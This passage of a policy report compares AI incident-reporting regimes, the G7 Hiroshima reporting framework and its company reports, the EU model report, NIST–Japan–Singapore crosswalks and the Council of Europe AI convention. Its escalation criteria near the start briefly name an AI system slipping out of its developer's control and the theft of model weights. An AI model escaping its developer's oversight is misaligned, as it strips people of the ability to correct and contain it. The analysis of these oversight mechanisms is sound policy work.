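3. Did it involve help with weapons of mass destruction, theft of a model's weights or loss of the developer's control? If so, it escalates immediately.
4. Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents? If so, they assess the incidents together.
5. What kind of harm has occurred, and has it reached level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic)?
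6. Does containing it require several countries to work together?
7. Has it caused permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. Was it a near miss that exposed a weakness in other systems or countries?

Five cases escalated, including a cyber-espionage campaign that used Anthropic's Claude. Two led to an alert, which means countries should share information. One of these, an exposed database on a platform for AI agents, qualified under the question on near misses. The framework discarded the other three, including an alleged ricin poisoning plot in which nobody had confirmed that AI played a part.

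The criteria worked best for sudden, severe events with a clear cause, and less well for many small harms. For example, users of the image generator in xAI's chatbot Grok made about 6,700 sexualised images an hour at the peak, without the consent of the people shown. The images would not have qualified for escalation if judged one at a time. Gomez and colleagues say that they did qualify as a group, because the combined harm was severe enough. But they also report that the case did not reach level 4 in any single category of harm, which is hard to reconcile with their rule for escalation.

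Under the OECD's definitions, a "series of events" can be an incident, and small incidents can add up to a serious one. But neither the OECD form nor the Commission's template has a field for linking a report to earlier ones with the same cause.

Gomez and colleagues also criticise the thresholds in existing laws. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, sets clear but very high thresholds, such as serious injury or death of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage. The AI Act's test of infringing fundamental rights obligations is hard for a developer to measure. EU rules on technology failures in finance are a possible compromise, as they combine several moderate thresholds, such as 100,000 affected clients or an outage of more than 24 hours.

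Some harms have no clear beginning or end, so they are hard to report as separate incidents. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 500,000 ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania each week. Gomez and colleagues propose that companies measure the normal rate of such harms and report abnormal changes, as banks do with fraud losses. A hiring company that normally rejects 2 per cent of qualified applicants by mistake might have to report a rise to 4 per cent. This would require agreed categories of harm and far more data than authorities now have.

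The test used ten hand-picked cases, which can show how the criteria fail but not how often. The people who designed the criteria also applied them. They did not test a large sample of trivial incidents, so the false alarm rate is unknown.

But events have supported their concern about high thresholds. California officials said that OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI did notify EU authorities, but GovAI notes that the EU's rules do not require an independent investigation.

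### Learning or accountability

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, identify seven choices that anyone who sets up a reporting system has to make. They drew these from a literature review and from nine US industries, including nuclear power, aviation, pharmaceuticals and dams. Applied to the OECD form and Article 73, their list shows how little the two have in common beyond definitions:

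| Choice | OECD form | Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning | Learning and accountability |
| Who reports to whom | Anyone, to the OECD or an authority that adopts the form | Mainly providers, to national authorities |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights and security | Mainly safety and rights |
| How far the danger has gone | From hazards to actual harm | Actual harm |
| Enforcement | Voluntary | Mandatory |
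| Anonymity | Submitter gives an email address and affiliation | Submitter gives full contact details |
| What happens afterwards | Analysis and sharing of information | Investigation and possible regulatory action |

Wei and Heim argue that one system rarely achieves both learning and accountability. People report their mistakes more readily when they don't expect punishment, but a regulator that never punishes anyone cannot hold companies to account. The Commission wants Article 73 to serve both goals. Its template provides some support for learning, because submitting a report is not an admission that the system failed. But the report goes to an authority that can order a company to withdraw its product.

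Aviation deals with this by using several reporting systems. The US Federal Aviation Administration runs at least eight voluntary programmes for groups such as pilots, air traffic controllers and technicians. A study that Wei and Heim cite estimated that the agency's systems captured 91 per cent of collisions between aircraft and wildlife. Most reports came through one system, but at least ten others contributed.

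It is uncertain how well this would carry over to AI. Wei and Heim chose industries with well-established reporting, so their cases offer little evidence about why reporting systems fail. AI incidents can also be harder to notice than a bird strike on a plane, since a rejected applicant may never learn that software made the decision.

Still, the comparison supports a separate, voluntary channel for near misses, run by a body that cannot fine anyone. The OECD cannot issue fines, and its form already includes "hazard" as an option. But an employer that catches a faulty update before it causes harm cannot submit the form until the OECD opens AIM to submissions.

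## The G7 reporting framework for developers of advanced AI

The OECD runs a voluntary questionnaire on AI risk management as part of the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP), which the G7 started at its summit in Hiroshima in May 2023. Companies and other organisations have published about 60 reports under it since April 2025, whereas hardly anyone uses the OECD's incident form yet. The OECD does not check whether the reports are accurate.

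### From a code of conduct to a questionnaire

In December 2023, G7 ministers adopted principles for everyone who works with advanced AI and a code of conduct for the organisations that develop it. The code lists 11 actions, such as finding and reducing risks, reporting publicly on what a system can and cannot do, and labelling AI-generated content. Inside Global Tech's *OECD launches voluntary reporting framework on AI risk management practices* (2025) notes that neither the code nor the framework's questionnaire is based on binding law.

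The code originally gave outsiders no way to tell whether a company that endorsed it had changed anything. According to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), the G7 therefore asked the OECD in 2024 to find a way to monitor how organisations applied it. Twenty organisations in ten countries tested a draft questionnaire that summer, according to a timeline on the *Hiroshima AI Process* page of CAIDP, a US policy group. The OECD launched the finished version in February 2025.

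An organisation can take part if its country belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or has adopted the OECD's AI principles. China appears to meet none of these conditions, which would exclude its developers. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study of the first 24 reports, gives the OECD's definition of an advanced AI system. This is nearly the same as the OECD's definition of *any* AI system, so a seller of hiring software could report alongside OpenAI.

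### The 39 questions

The first version of the questionnaire had seven sections:

| Section | Questions | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification and evaluation | 8 | Types of risk, testing, outside experts |
| Risk management and information security | 8 | Response to risks, bias, copyright, privacy, protection of model weights |
| Transparency reporting | 5 | Published documentation, sources of training data |
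| Organisational governance and incident management | 8 | Staff training, records of incidents, sharing information about them |
| Content authentication and provenance | 2 | Telling users that they are dealing with AI, watermarks |
| Research and investment | 4 | Safety research, social and environmental risks |
| Human and global interests | 4 | Education, work with civil society, the UN's development goals |

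The published reports reproduce the questions. In the first section, an organisation explains how it classifies "different types of risks related to AI" and how it tests a model's "fitness for moving beyond the development stage". It can answer both questions by describing a procedure, without naming a risk it found in a product or giving a test result.

The framework's most important omission is a question about risk thresholds, meaning how much risk is too much. The closest question is "How do testing measures inform actions to address identified risks?", which a company can answer without naming a test result that would stop a release. For example, a seller of hiring software could truthfully write that it retrains the model whenever tests reveal age bias. It would not have to mention that it considers the problem solved once the software wrongly rejects only one in ten qualified older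 applicants.

The questions on incidents are also about procedure. One is "Does your organization share and report incident-related information publicly?" A company can answer yes and explain its policy without describing any incident, whereas the OECD's incident form covers one event at a time.

Several questions combine unrelated subjects. One question in the first section covers a company's risk metrics, the channels through which outsiders can report flaws, and rewards for people who disclose them. If a company answers only part of such a question, readers can easily overlook what is missing.

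### Who reported in 2025

The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* announced the first round of published reports, which came from 19 organisations. By the end of 2025, the OECD had reports from 25. Bogen and colleagues analysed the 24 that had appeared by late November. Japanese organisations wrote nine of these and American ones seven. Canada and Germany accounted for two reports each, while South Korea, Israel, Denmark and Romania had one apiece. None came from France, Italy or the United Kingdom, which are all G7 members.

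The list compiled by Bogen and colleagues includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Meta, xAI or Mistral AI. Eighteen of the 24 organisations had at least 250 employees. The smaller ones included a South Korean preparatory school and a German consultancy that used its report to outline the advice it gives clients.

These varied organisations interpreted the task in different ways. Bogen and colleagues found that 13 reports covered company-wide practices, ten combined these with information on specific models, and one mainly concerned specific models. Eight organisations wrote as developers and six as deployers, while the rest mixed the two or took another approach. The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages, and Microsoft's was the longest.

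### Anthropic and OpenAI on the same questions

Anthropic and OpenAI make competing products and published their reports within ten minutes of each other on 15 April 2025, so the two reports should be among the easiest to compare.

| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| How does it classify risks? | Refers to a section of its Transparency Hub, part of its website | Describes two levels of dangerous capability, three levels of acceptability and eight areas of concern |
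| How does it test models before release? | Refers to another section of the hub | Describes attacks on its models by people and by software, with an example |
| Does it use incident reports to identify risks? | Yes | Yes |
| Does it use independent experts? | Refers to the hub | Refers to its answer on testing |

In Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), 32 of the 39 answers do little more than direct the reader to other pages. Anthropic may have described its risk assessment just as fully on those pages, so the short answers are not evidence that it manages risks less carefully. But a company can change its website at any time, so someone who wants to know in 2027 how Anthropic classified risks in April 2025 would need an archived copy of those pages.

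OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is much more informative on its own. OpenAI writes that a model with "High" capability needs sufficient safeguards before release, and that one with "Critical" capability needs them before further development. It sorts risks into those it accepts, those it has to reduce and those it rejects. It also reports that more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, tried to provoke harmful behaviour from its GPT-4o model.

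Even so, a reader cannot work out from this answer when OpenAI would hold back a model. OpenAI refers to "defined risk thresholds" without giving them, and it defines "High" in a separate document. It also combines the two meanings of risk. It judges risks by their likelihood and their potential impact on "users, the public, and OpenAI", and it includes "reputational" among its types of risk. The same scheme therefore covers both help with a biological attack and bad publicity for the company, and OpenAI does not explain how it weighs one against the other.

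The two companies' answers match exactly only on the yes-or-no question about incident reports. Those answers can be compared directly, but they give almost no information about how either company uses such reports.

The same pattern appears across the first round of reports. Bogen and colleagues found that large companies with many public documents tended to link to them, while smaller organisations answered more directly. About a third of the reports relied heavily on links. As a result, reports from the companies whose models matter most tend to be the least useful on their own.

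### The 2026 revision

The OECD launched version 2.0 of the framework in Paris on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. It kept the seven sections but changed some of the questions. Several now combine tick boxes with space for an explanation. Organisations also state whether they develop models, develop applications or deploy AI, so they can focus on the questions relevant to their role. New questions cover AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence.

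These changes address much of the difficulty of comparing reports. *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?* (Hersey, 2025) had attributed the wide variation in the first reports partly to the unstructured form. If every company ticks a box for each type of test it runs, readers can easily see which companies run which tests. But two companies can tick the same box for very different work. For example, if one seller of hiring software tries ten invented CVs and another tests 10,000 real applications, both could truthfully report that they test for bias.

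By the launch, 57 organisations had pledged to report under the new version, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The OECD's list (2026) includes Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Salesforce, but not Anthropic, Meta or xAI. Many of the organisations are French, such as the advertising firm Criteo and RATP, which runs the Paris metro. The Japanese ministry has published a guide for organisations that want to take part.

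France held the G7 presidency in 2026, and Japan, which had the most reports in 2025, launched the Hiroshima process during its own presidency. Organisations seem to join mainly when their own government promotes the framework. If so, participation could fall in countries whose governments stop promoting it.

The OECD received 31 pledges between June and September 2026, but reports were slow to follow. It published reports from OpenAI, Microsoft and the Canadian developer Cohere on 2 October, and the OECD list shows four more in November, from organisations in France, Japan, South Korea and the United States. The OECD originally asked organisations that wanted to be included in its next analysis to submit reports by 1 September, but it has since extended the deadline to 15 January 2027.

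### The OECD's analysis of the answers

The OECD's first analysis of the reports, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, appeared in September 2025. It covered 20 reports and is mostly descriptive. An OECD summary, *G7 HAIP report insights for AI governance and risk management*, begins by reporting that organisations' methods of identifying risks vary as much as their concerns. Many were developing more sophisticated methods, such as attacking their own models to find weaknesses or using AI tools to understand how a model behaves. Hersey also noted how often companies named EU legislation as an influence on their practices, even though no EU law required these reports.

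With tick boxes, the OECD can give more precise figures. OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, published on 23 November 2026, introduces the 31 reports under version 2.0, and OECD's *Governing agentic AI* followed on 1 December with results on AI agents:

| Practice reported | Organisations |
|---|---|
| Build or deploy AI agents | 26 of 31 |
| Have specific ways to identify risks from agents | 20 of those 26 (77 per cent) |
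| Describe how they cover agents when managing risks over a system's life | 16 of 26 (62 per cent) |
| Assess the whole system, including the agent's tools, data and connections | 8 of 26 (31 per cent) |

The last figure is the most useful because an agent built on a harmless model can still do damage if someone connects it to a payment system or a patient database. Fewer than a third of these organisations describe an assessment that would cover this risk. Size does not fully explain the difference, since one of the eight that do has fewer than ten employees. That organisation checks what each AI tool can access and what the tool could do without a person's involvement.

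These percentages are weak evidence about the industry as a whole. Reporting was voluntary, and organisations with no controls on their agents have little reason to disclose this, so the industry-wide shares are probably lower. The percentages are also based on what organisations wrote, so they may miss an organisation that assesses its agents thoroughly but describes this badly.

### The EU's model report

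The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires signatories to write a "Safety and Security Model Report" on each general-purpose model with systemic risk. The report covers some of the same subjects as the G7 questionnaire, but in a form a regulator can act on.

| | G7 reporting framework | Model report under the EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | An organisation's practices, sometimes with details of models | One model |
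| Content | Mainly descriptions of procedures | The model and its expected uses, the results of the risk analysis, the safeguards, and why the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Recipient | The OECD and the public | The AI Office |
| Timing | Once a year | Before release, with later updates |
| Publication | In full | A summary, where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks |
| Verification | The OECD checks eligibility, completeness and links | The AI Office can demand documents and evaluate the model |
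| False or missing answer | The OECD can remove the organisation from its list | The Commission can investigate and, for a breach of the AI Act, impose a fine |

The most important difference is the requirement to justify the remaining risk. A signatory has to explain why it considers the risk from the particular model acceptable, and under what foreseeable conditions it would no longer be acceptable. It also has to include reports from any independent evaluators, or explain why there are none. Anthropic's and OpenAI's answers on risk classification would not be enough, because neither applies the company's scheme to a model and gives the result.

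The Commission cannot fine a company just for breaking a promise in the Code, since signing is voluntary. But a poor model report could lead the AI Office to examine whether the company has broken Article 55 of the AI Act. The Commission can also punish a misleading answer to a formal request for information.

Under the G7 framework, organisations attest that their answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions". The staff can remove an organisation from the list if it gave inaccurate information or acted against what it had reported. In practice, someone else, perhaps a journalist or a former employee, would have to discover the discrepancy.

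The OECD does not seem to enforce even its simpler rules strictly. Organisations are supposed to report at least every 12 months or risk removal from the list. Microsoft and OpenAI are both on the list, although they appear to have gone more than 17 months between their reports of April 2025 and October 2026. The OECD was revising the questionnaire for part of that time, which may be why it was lenient.

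Anyone can read the G7 reports, which is one advantage over model reports. A hospital choosing between two AI suppliers has no right to see their model reports, and a summary may leave out what the hospital needs. The G7 framework also covers companies that have no powerful model of their own. A seller of hiring software built on someone else's model does not have to write a model report, but it can publish a G7 report for employers to read.

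### What the reports are worth

Bogen and colleagues give a mixed assessment. Most organisations described how they govern AI without clearly separating what they already do from what they plan to do. They reported that they test their models but rarely gave error rates or other results. Bogen and colleagues warn that without more evidence of what happens in practice, both readers and companies may come to see the reports as a public relations exercise.

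Organisations choose whether to report, and fewer than half of the 17 on the task force that informed the framework's development submitted a report in the first round. Even organisations that knew the questionnaire well often did not complete it. Many potential readers also know little about the framework. In a survey with 110 responses, about half of the respondents had heard of it but did not know it in detail.

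Sara Hooker, then vice president of research at the AI developer Cohere, also questioned in February 2025 how far anyone could act on voluntary commitments in the long term, according to MLex. But she saw value in the OECD's attempt to standardise the questions. The OECD's *From black box AI to operational AI transparency* makes the stronger argument that a common template creates "a baseline of accountability" on which later standards can build.

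Supporters can also point out that fifty-seven countries and one region have joined the HAIP Friends Group, whose members support the Hiroshima process. Few of them could get a binding treaty on AI through their parliaments soon. Participation can also take little work. Anthropic's report was only ten pages long, and three organisations with fewer than ten employees submitted reports in the first round. However, Bogen and colleagues heard that the open format was a burden because companies had to spend time deciding what to include. Version 2.0 should reduce that burden.

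The most practical argument for voluntary reporting is that it prepares companies for binding duties. Organisations told Bogen and colleagues that writing a report can help them clarify who is responsible for what and find gaps in their policies. A seller of hiring software that has no written method for classifying risks would be better off discovering this now than in December 2027, when Article 9 starts to apply to it. But companies don't practise the hardest parts of Article 9 by filling in the questionnaire. Those parts are choosing a threshold, testing the product against it and defending the result.

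The OECD guest article *Bridging frameworks* (September 2026) describes an attempt by CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, to measure the framework's overlap with EU rules. CeSIA found that 80 per cent of the questions in version 2.0 concern requirements that also appear in the AI Act or the Code of Practice. Of these, 58 per cent aligned strongly or partially, which is about 46 per cent of all questions. The rest have weak alignment or none.

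The article presents the overlap mainly as a benefit to companies that already comply with EU law, since they can reuse their evidence in a G7 report. A company that starts with the G7 report benefits less, because a paragraph on how it usually tests its products cannot replace the test results for a particular product.

### No formal recognition

No government appears to have given these reports legal effect. Unlike following a harmonised standard, submitting a G7 report creates no presumption that a company complies with the AI Act. The OECD stresses that listing an organisation neither endorses it nor certifies that it follows the code of conduct. *Why your organisation should learn about HAIP*, a community post on the European Commission's Futurium website, calls the framework "a strategic complement to regulation", but this is not an official position.

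Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments could count a meaningful report in a company's favour when they buy AI systems or award funding, which would give companies a stronger reason to take part. Officials would then need a way to tell good reports from bad ones, which companies may resist. Participants objected when University of Tokyo researchers proposed a system for scoring or ranking the reports. Some companies that submit reports also help design the questionnaire. Microsoft, for instance, contributed to the task force that developed version 2.0, according to IT Brief Australia.

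## Mappings between US, Japanese and Singaporean guidance

The United States, Japan and Singapore each have their own voluntary guide to managing AI risk, and officials publish tables, called crosswalks, that match the parts of one guide with the parts of another. This is less ambitious than the G7 framework, which has the same questions for every company. NIST and Singapore published their crosswalk in October 2023, and National Law Review describes it as the first such exercise between two governments. NIST and Japan published two more in 2024.

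### What companies do under each guide

NIST released its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) on 26 January 2023 "for voluntary use", as NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, the agency's page on it, puts it. The framework has four functions:

- **govern**: set policies, responsibilities and training, including for software that comes from other companies
- **map**: work out what the system is for, whom it could affect, and what its benefits and costs are
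- **measure**: test the system for qualities such as reliability, safety, security and fairness
- **manage**: decide which risks to act on first, respond to them, and plan for recovery when something goes wrong

These functions contain 19 categories, which are divided into subcategories that describe outcomes. Under Measure 2.11, for example, a company evaluates fairness and bias and documents the results. According to NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the actions "do not constitute a checklist", and companies may choose which categories to apply. A seller of hiring software could therefore test for age bias, skip the subcategories on oversight by recruiters, and still truthfully claim to use the framework.

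Japan's communications and industry ministries issued the AI Guidelines for Business in April 2024, according to CSIS (2025), a US think tank. Most of the ten principles are familiar, such as safety, fairness and transparency, but companies should also educate the people they deal with about AI, preserve fair competition and promote innovation. Separate appendices contain advice for developers, providers and business users, so a "provider" in the Japanese guidelines is someone other than the developer, unlike a provider under the EU's AI Act.

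Singapore's AI Verify is the most like a checklist. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates the country's digital sector, launched a trial version with the data protection commission in May 2022. Each of its 11 principles gives companies an outcome to achieve, a process for achieving it and the evidence to keep. In an example on transparency from AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework*, the outcome is that users and other people concerned know the system's purpose and limits, the process is to write a policy on communicating with consumers, and the evidence is that policy. The website lists 106 such checks, ranging from one for explainability to 17 for safety. Separate software tools run technical tests.

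No authority can fine a company for ignoring any of the three guides. According to the consultancy Tech Jack Solutions, companies assess themselves under AI Verify and don't receive a pass or fail.

### How officials make a crosswalk

To make a crosswalk, officials start with the items in one guide, search the other guide for passages on the same subject, and list the matches side by side. The more useful crosswalks also describe how the matched passages differ.

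A match between two guides may hold in only one direction. If one guide tells companies to test hiring software for age bias and another tells them to test it for bias against any group, a company that follows the second also satisfies the first, but testing only for age bias doesn't satisfy the second. For this reason, South Korea's Telecommunications Technology Association made a table for each direction in its crosswalk between its own guidebook and the AI RMF, hosted by NIST (2024). Where a Korean item covers only part of a NIST subcategory, the association marked the link in one table and left it out of the other. The crosswalks with Singapore have no such marks.

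What a crosswalk covers also depends on which document supplies its rows. In the second crosswalk with Japan, the rows are topics from the Playbook, NIST's companion to its framework. Fair competition is not a Playbook topic, so it has no row, and a reader who looked only at this table could miss that the Japanese guidelines cover it.

### The crosswalks with AI Verify

NIST and IMDA made their first crosswalk under a US-Singapore trade and technology partnership. The document is dated 12 October 2023. Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore's AI Verify Testing Framework* gives its publication date as 13 October, and NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* lists it with the date 10 October.

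All 19 NIST categories have matches, which makes the two guides look almost interchangeable. But the table in NIST (2023) gives only the numbers of the AI Verify items, without any comment on how well they fit. This is the row on third parties:

| NIST category | Matching AI Verify items |
|---|---|
| GOVERN 6: how the company deals with other firms' software and data, and with its supply chain in general | Accountability 9.5; Data Governance 8.1 to 8.4; Reproducibility 3.13; Safety 4.4 and 4.5; Transparency 1.1.2 |

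GOVERN 6 has two subcategories. The first covers the risks of using third parties' products, including infringement of their intellectual property. The second covers contingency plans for failures in third parties' data or AI systems. A company whose hiring software runs on someone else's model needs such a plan, but the row doesn't show which of the items on the right, if any, covers it.

A second crosswalk, in NIST (2025), is much more precise. Published in May 2025, it maps an updated AI Verify to NIST's Generative AI Profile, a 2024 supplement that suggests more than 200 actions for managing the risks of generative AI. For example, it maps all seven actions on contingency plans to safety check 4.5.2, and some of them to security checks as well, so a company can see which checks to look at.

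Even this version has no column for differences. One accountability check, 9.10.1, appears beside 19 NIST actions and is unlikely to cover them all fully, so a company that has completed the check would still have to read each action and decide what is missing.

### The crosswalks with Japan's guidelines

The first crosswalk with Japan covers terminology and dates from 29 April 2024, ten days after the industry ministry announced the guidelines. The second covers concepts. NIST lists Japan's AI Safety Institute as the provider of both and dates the second to 17 September 2024, although DataGuidance's *AI Safety Institute publishes NIST AI RMF and AI Guidelines for Business* reports that the institute published it on 27 September.

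NIST's *Crosswalk 1* prints definitions from the two guides next to each other. The row on accuracy reads:

| NIST | Japan |
|---|---|
| "closeness of results of observations, computations, or estimates to the true values" or values accepted as true | "The AI works satisfactorily for the requirements" |

The employer in the earlier example uses software that finds enough good candidates but wrongly rejects 100 qualified people over fifty. The software satisfies the employer's requirements, so it is accurate in the Japanese sense. NIST's definition requires comparing the software's decisions with who was actually qualified, so the 100 rejections count as errors. If a Japanese seller calls the software "accurate", an American customer therefore cannot assume that anyone has measured its error rate.

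The two institutes also recorded gaps in each document that prevented a comparison. The Japanese guidelines do not define validation, explainability, interpretability or privacy, and do not clearly mention resilience. NIST's framework does not define "human-centric" or fair competition. The EU-US glossary did not record such gaps for "risk" or "provider".

NIST's *Crosswalk 2* covers 39 topics. For 33 of them, the comparison reads "No differences noted". A footnote explains that this means no *major* conceptual differences were identified, and that others may exist. The other six rows describe differences. On retiring a system, for example, NIST's subcategories deal with shutting it down safely and deciding who is responsible, while the Japanese guidelines deal with what to disclose to stakeholders afterwards. An employer that followed the Japanese guidelines when it stopped using its hiring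 software would have informed the people affected, but might have no plan for closing recruiters' accounts or handling applications still in the system. The matching Japanese passages are in the appendix for business users, so the row offers no Japanese guidance for the company that sold the software.

Some of the 33 other rows are less reliable. One row covers both security and resilience and notes no differences, although the first crosswalk had found no clear mention of resilience in the Japanese text. The same row cites the eighth Japanese principle, which seems to be the one on education, instead of the fifth, which is on security. This is probably a mistake, but a company that relied on the row would start with the wrong passage.

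### A seller with a completed AI Verify file

Singapore set up the AI Verify Foundation to develop the AI Verify framework with industry. The foundation lists 12 companies and organisations that it consulted, including Google, DBS Bank and Singapore Airlines. They may not have completed the framework's checks, so this example uses an invented company. The company sells hiring software in Singapore and has worked through AI Verify. An American customer now wants to know how it meets NIST's framework.

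| NIST outcome | What the seller has on file | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Map 2.2: document the system's limits and how people will use and oversee its output | A communication policy and the notice it gives employers | Instructions for recruiters who review the rankings |
| Measure 2.11: evaluate fairness and document the results | Rates of wrongful rejection by age group | Nothing for age; other groups, if it has not tested them |
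| Govern 6.2: plan for failures of third-party AI | A plan for switching to another model | A record that the plan works |
| Measure 2.4: monitor the system in use | A monitoring procedure | Data from employers |
| Govern 3.1: involve a diverse team in decisions about risk | Nothing specific | A record of who took part |

The first crosswalk lists a match for the category behind every row, including the last. This saved some searching, but the seller still had to compare the subcategories with its own documents to find the gaps. NIST warns that a listed crosswalk does not imply that either resource "comprehensively covers the contents of the other". AI Verify Foundation was more optimistic when it announced the crosswalk, saying companies would be able to use AI Verify to achieve the desired outcomes of both frameworks.

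If a company sells hiring software in the EU, the documentation it prepared under the US and Singaporean frameworks will not be enough to meet Article 9 of the AI Act. Suppose a fairness test shows that the software wrongly rejects 25 per cent of qualified applicants over fifty and 2 per cent of younger ones. The seller has evaluated bias and documented the result, which is all that Measure 2.11 of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework involves. Whether 25 per cent is too high depends on the "risk tolerance" the seller sets for itself under Map 1.5, and AI Verify has no passing score. Article 9 requires the seller to reduce the risk as far as is technically feasible, and an authority can disagree with the seller's judgment of the remaining risk.

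NIST and IMDA state in their 2025 crosswalk that "risk" in NIST's Generative AI Profile covers both benefits and harms, whereas the EU AI Act counts only harms. A seller can therefore reuse its test data in the EU but has to reassess what the data mean. Even full conformity with NIST's framework would not create the presumption of compliance with the Act that comes from following a harmonised standard.

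### Crosswalks out of date

All three guides have changed since officials first compared them.

| Crosswalk | Later changes to the guides | Updated? |
|---|---|---|
| NIST and AI Verify, October 2023 | AI Verify extended to generative AI in May 2025; draft of a new NIST framework in December 2026 | Only for NIST's Generative AI Profile |
| NIST and Japan, April and September 2024 | Version 1.1 of Japan's guidelines in March 2025; the same NIST draft | NIST lists no newer version |

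The update to AI Verify seems to have changed its numbering. In 2023, all three NIST categories on third parties mapped to Accountability 9.5. In the 2025 crosswalk, actions on third parties map most often to 9.7, while 9.5 appears beside actions on incidents. A company that uses the 2023 table with today's AI Verify could look up its supplier checks and find a process on a different topic. Officials can fix this kind of error in an afternoon if someone is responsible for doing it. NIST's list includes one such update, from August 2025, when the US standards body INCITS replaced the original crosswalk to ISO/IEC 23894.

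Mappings are harder to repair when policy changes. In July 2025 the White House, in its AI Action Plan, told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its framework, according to an update at the top of NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023). GOVERN 3 explicitly covers diversity, equity and inclusion, and NIST and IMDA had matched it to items under eight AI Verify headings. Japan's guidelines include measures against disinformation and a passage on ensuring diversity and inclusion. Neither Japan nor Singapore can prevent NIST from deleting its material on these subjects, which would leave their corresponding items without a US counterpart.

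NIST (2026) released a draft of the successor, "SI Risk Management Framework 2.0", for public comment on 9 December. The illustration with the announcement still shows govern, map, measure and manage, so the basic structure appears to remain. But every existing crosswalk refers to the first version or its supplement, so all of them will need a row-by-row check once the new text is final.

### Who uses them

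There is little evidence that companies use crosswalks. IMDA says its crosswalk with NIST is meant to reduce the cost to industry of meeting multiple requirements, but it doesn't estimate the savings or give an example of a company that saved money. The best sign of interest is that Microsoft supplied a crosswalk between NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001, and BSA, a software trade association, supplied one for its own framework. They may have done this partly to promote frameworks they already used, and neither crosswalk is evidence that anyone got through an audit or won a contract with less work.

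The savings may also be small here because NIST's framework and AI Verify are both voluntary, so a company that finds it too expensive to follow both can legally drop one. A crosswalk between them helps mainly when customers insist on different ones, as the American customer did above. A crosswalk between two sets of binding rules would be far more useful, but only if an authority in one country agreed to accept evidence prepared for the other. No such agreement accompanies these tables.

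Crosswalks are easy to agree on because no government has to change its guide, persuade a parliament or give up a definition it likes. NIST and Japan's AI Safety Institute finished their first one within days of the guidelines' publication, whereas the EU and the United States spent more than a year on a glossary and still could not include "risk". But a crosswalk leaves every difference in place. The US and Japanese guides still use "accuracy" in different senses, so a seller of hiring software still has to measure its error rate for a customer following one guide but not for a customer following the other.

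## The Council of Europe method for assessing human rights risk

The Council of Europe has produced a treaty on AI, the Framework Convention, and a voluntary method called HUDERIA for assessing how AI systems affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The treaty will bind the states that ratify it, but as of December 2026 it is not yet in force. Organisations can use as much or as little of HUDERIA as they like.

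### What the convention asks of states

The convention, which opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, uses the OECD's definition of an AI system. Digital Watch's *The Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2025) reports that speakers on a May 2025 panel presented it as the first binding international treaty on AI regulation.

Its main provision on risk is Article 16. Under the treaty text, the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, each state must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce the risks of AI systems to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Those measures must:

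- take account of what the system is for, where people use it, and how severe and probable its effects are
- consider, where appropriate, the views of people whose rights are at stake
- continue throughout the system's life, with monitoring and written records
- require tests, where appropriate, before first use and after significant changes

States must also assess whether to ban or suspend uses they consider incompatible with human rights. People affected by an AI-assisted decision should get enough information to contest it. Each state must have an independent body to oversee compliance and report to the other parties within two years of joining. The convention does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect national security. It also excludes most research on systems not yet available for use.

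The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) accepts existing laws, court decisions, administrative circulars and even non-binding guidance as "measures". A state could therefore argue that its discrimination law and some brief official guidance already satisfy much of Article 16.

The convention is even less strict about private companies. It applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf, such as a contractor that assesses benefit claims. For all other companies, a state only has to "address" the risks, and it must declare how it will do so. The Council of Europe confirms that voluntary measures can be enough.

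In the three declarations on record, Norway and the EU say they will apply the convention's principles and obligations to private companies, the EU through the AI Act, while Ukraine promises "other appropriate measures". If a private employer in Oslo uses hiring software that rejects older applicants, the convention's rules on discrimination and complaints would apply once Norway ratifies. Ukraine could instead choose a voluntary code for a similar employer in Kyiv.

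### One ratification out of five

The Dutch government's treaty register, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, listed 21 signatories on 23 October 2026. Fifteen are Council of Europe members, including the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Ukraine. The others are the EU, Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay.

Only the EU has ratified the treaty. It did so at a meeting of ministers in Chișinău on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), almost a year after the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025).

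The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, according to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Once it has them, it enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. Even if four more signatories had ratified on 24 October, the convention could not have entered into force before 1 February 2027.

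The EU's ratification does not count towards the three required from Council of Europe members, because the EU is not a member. No EU country has signed separately. The convention therefore depends on ratification by countries such as Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, which the EU's signature does not cover.

### The four steps of HUDERIA

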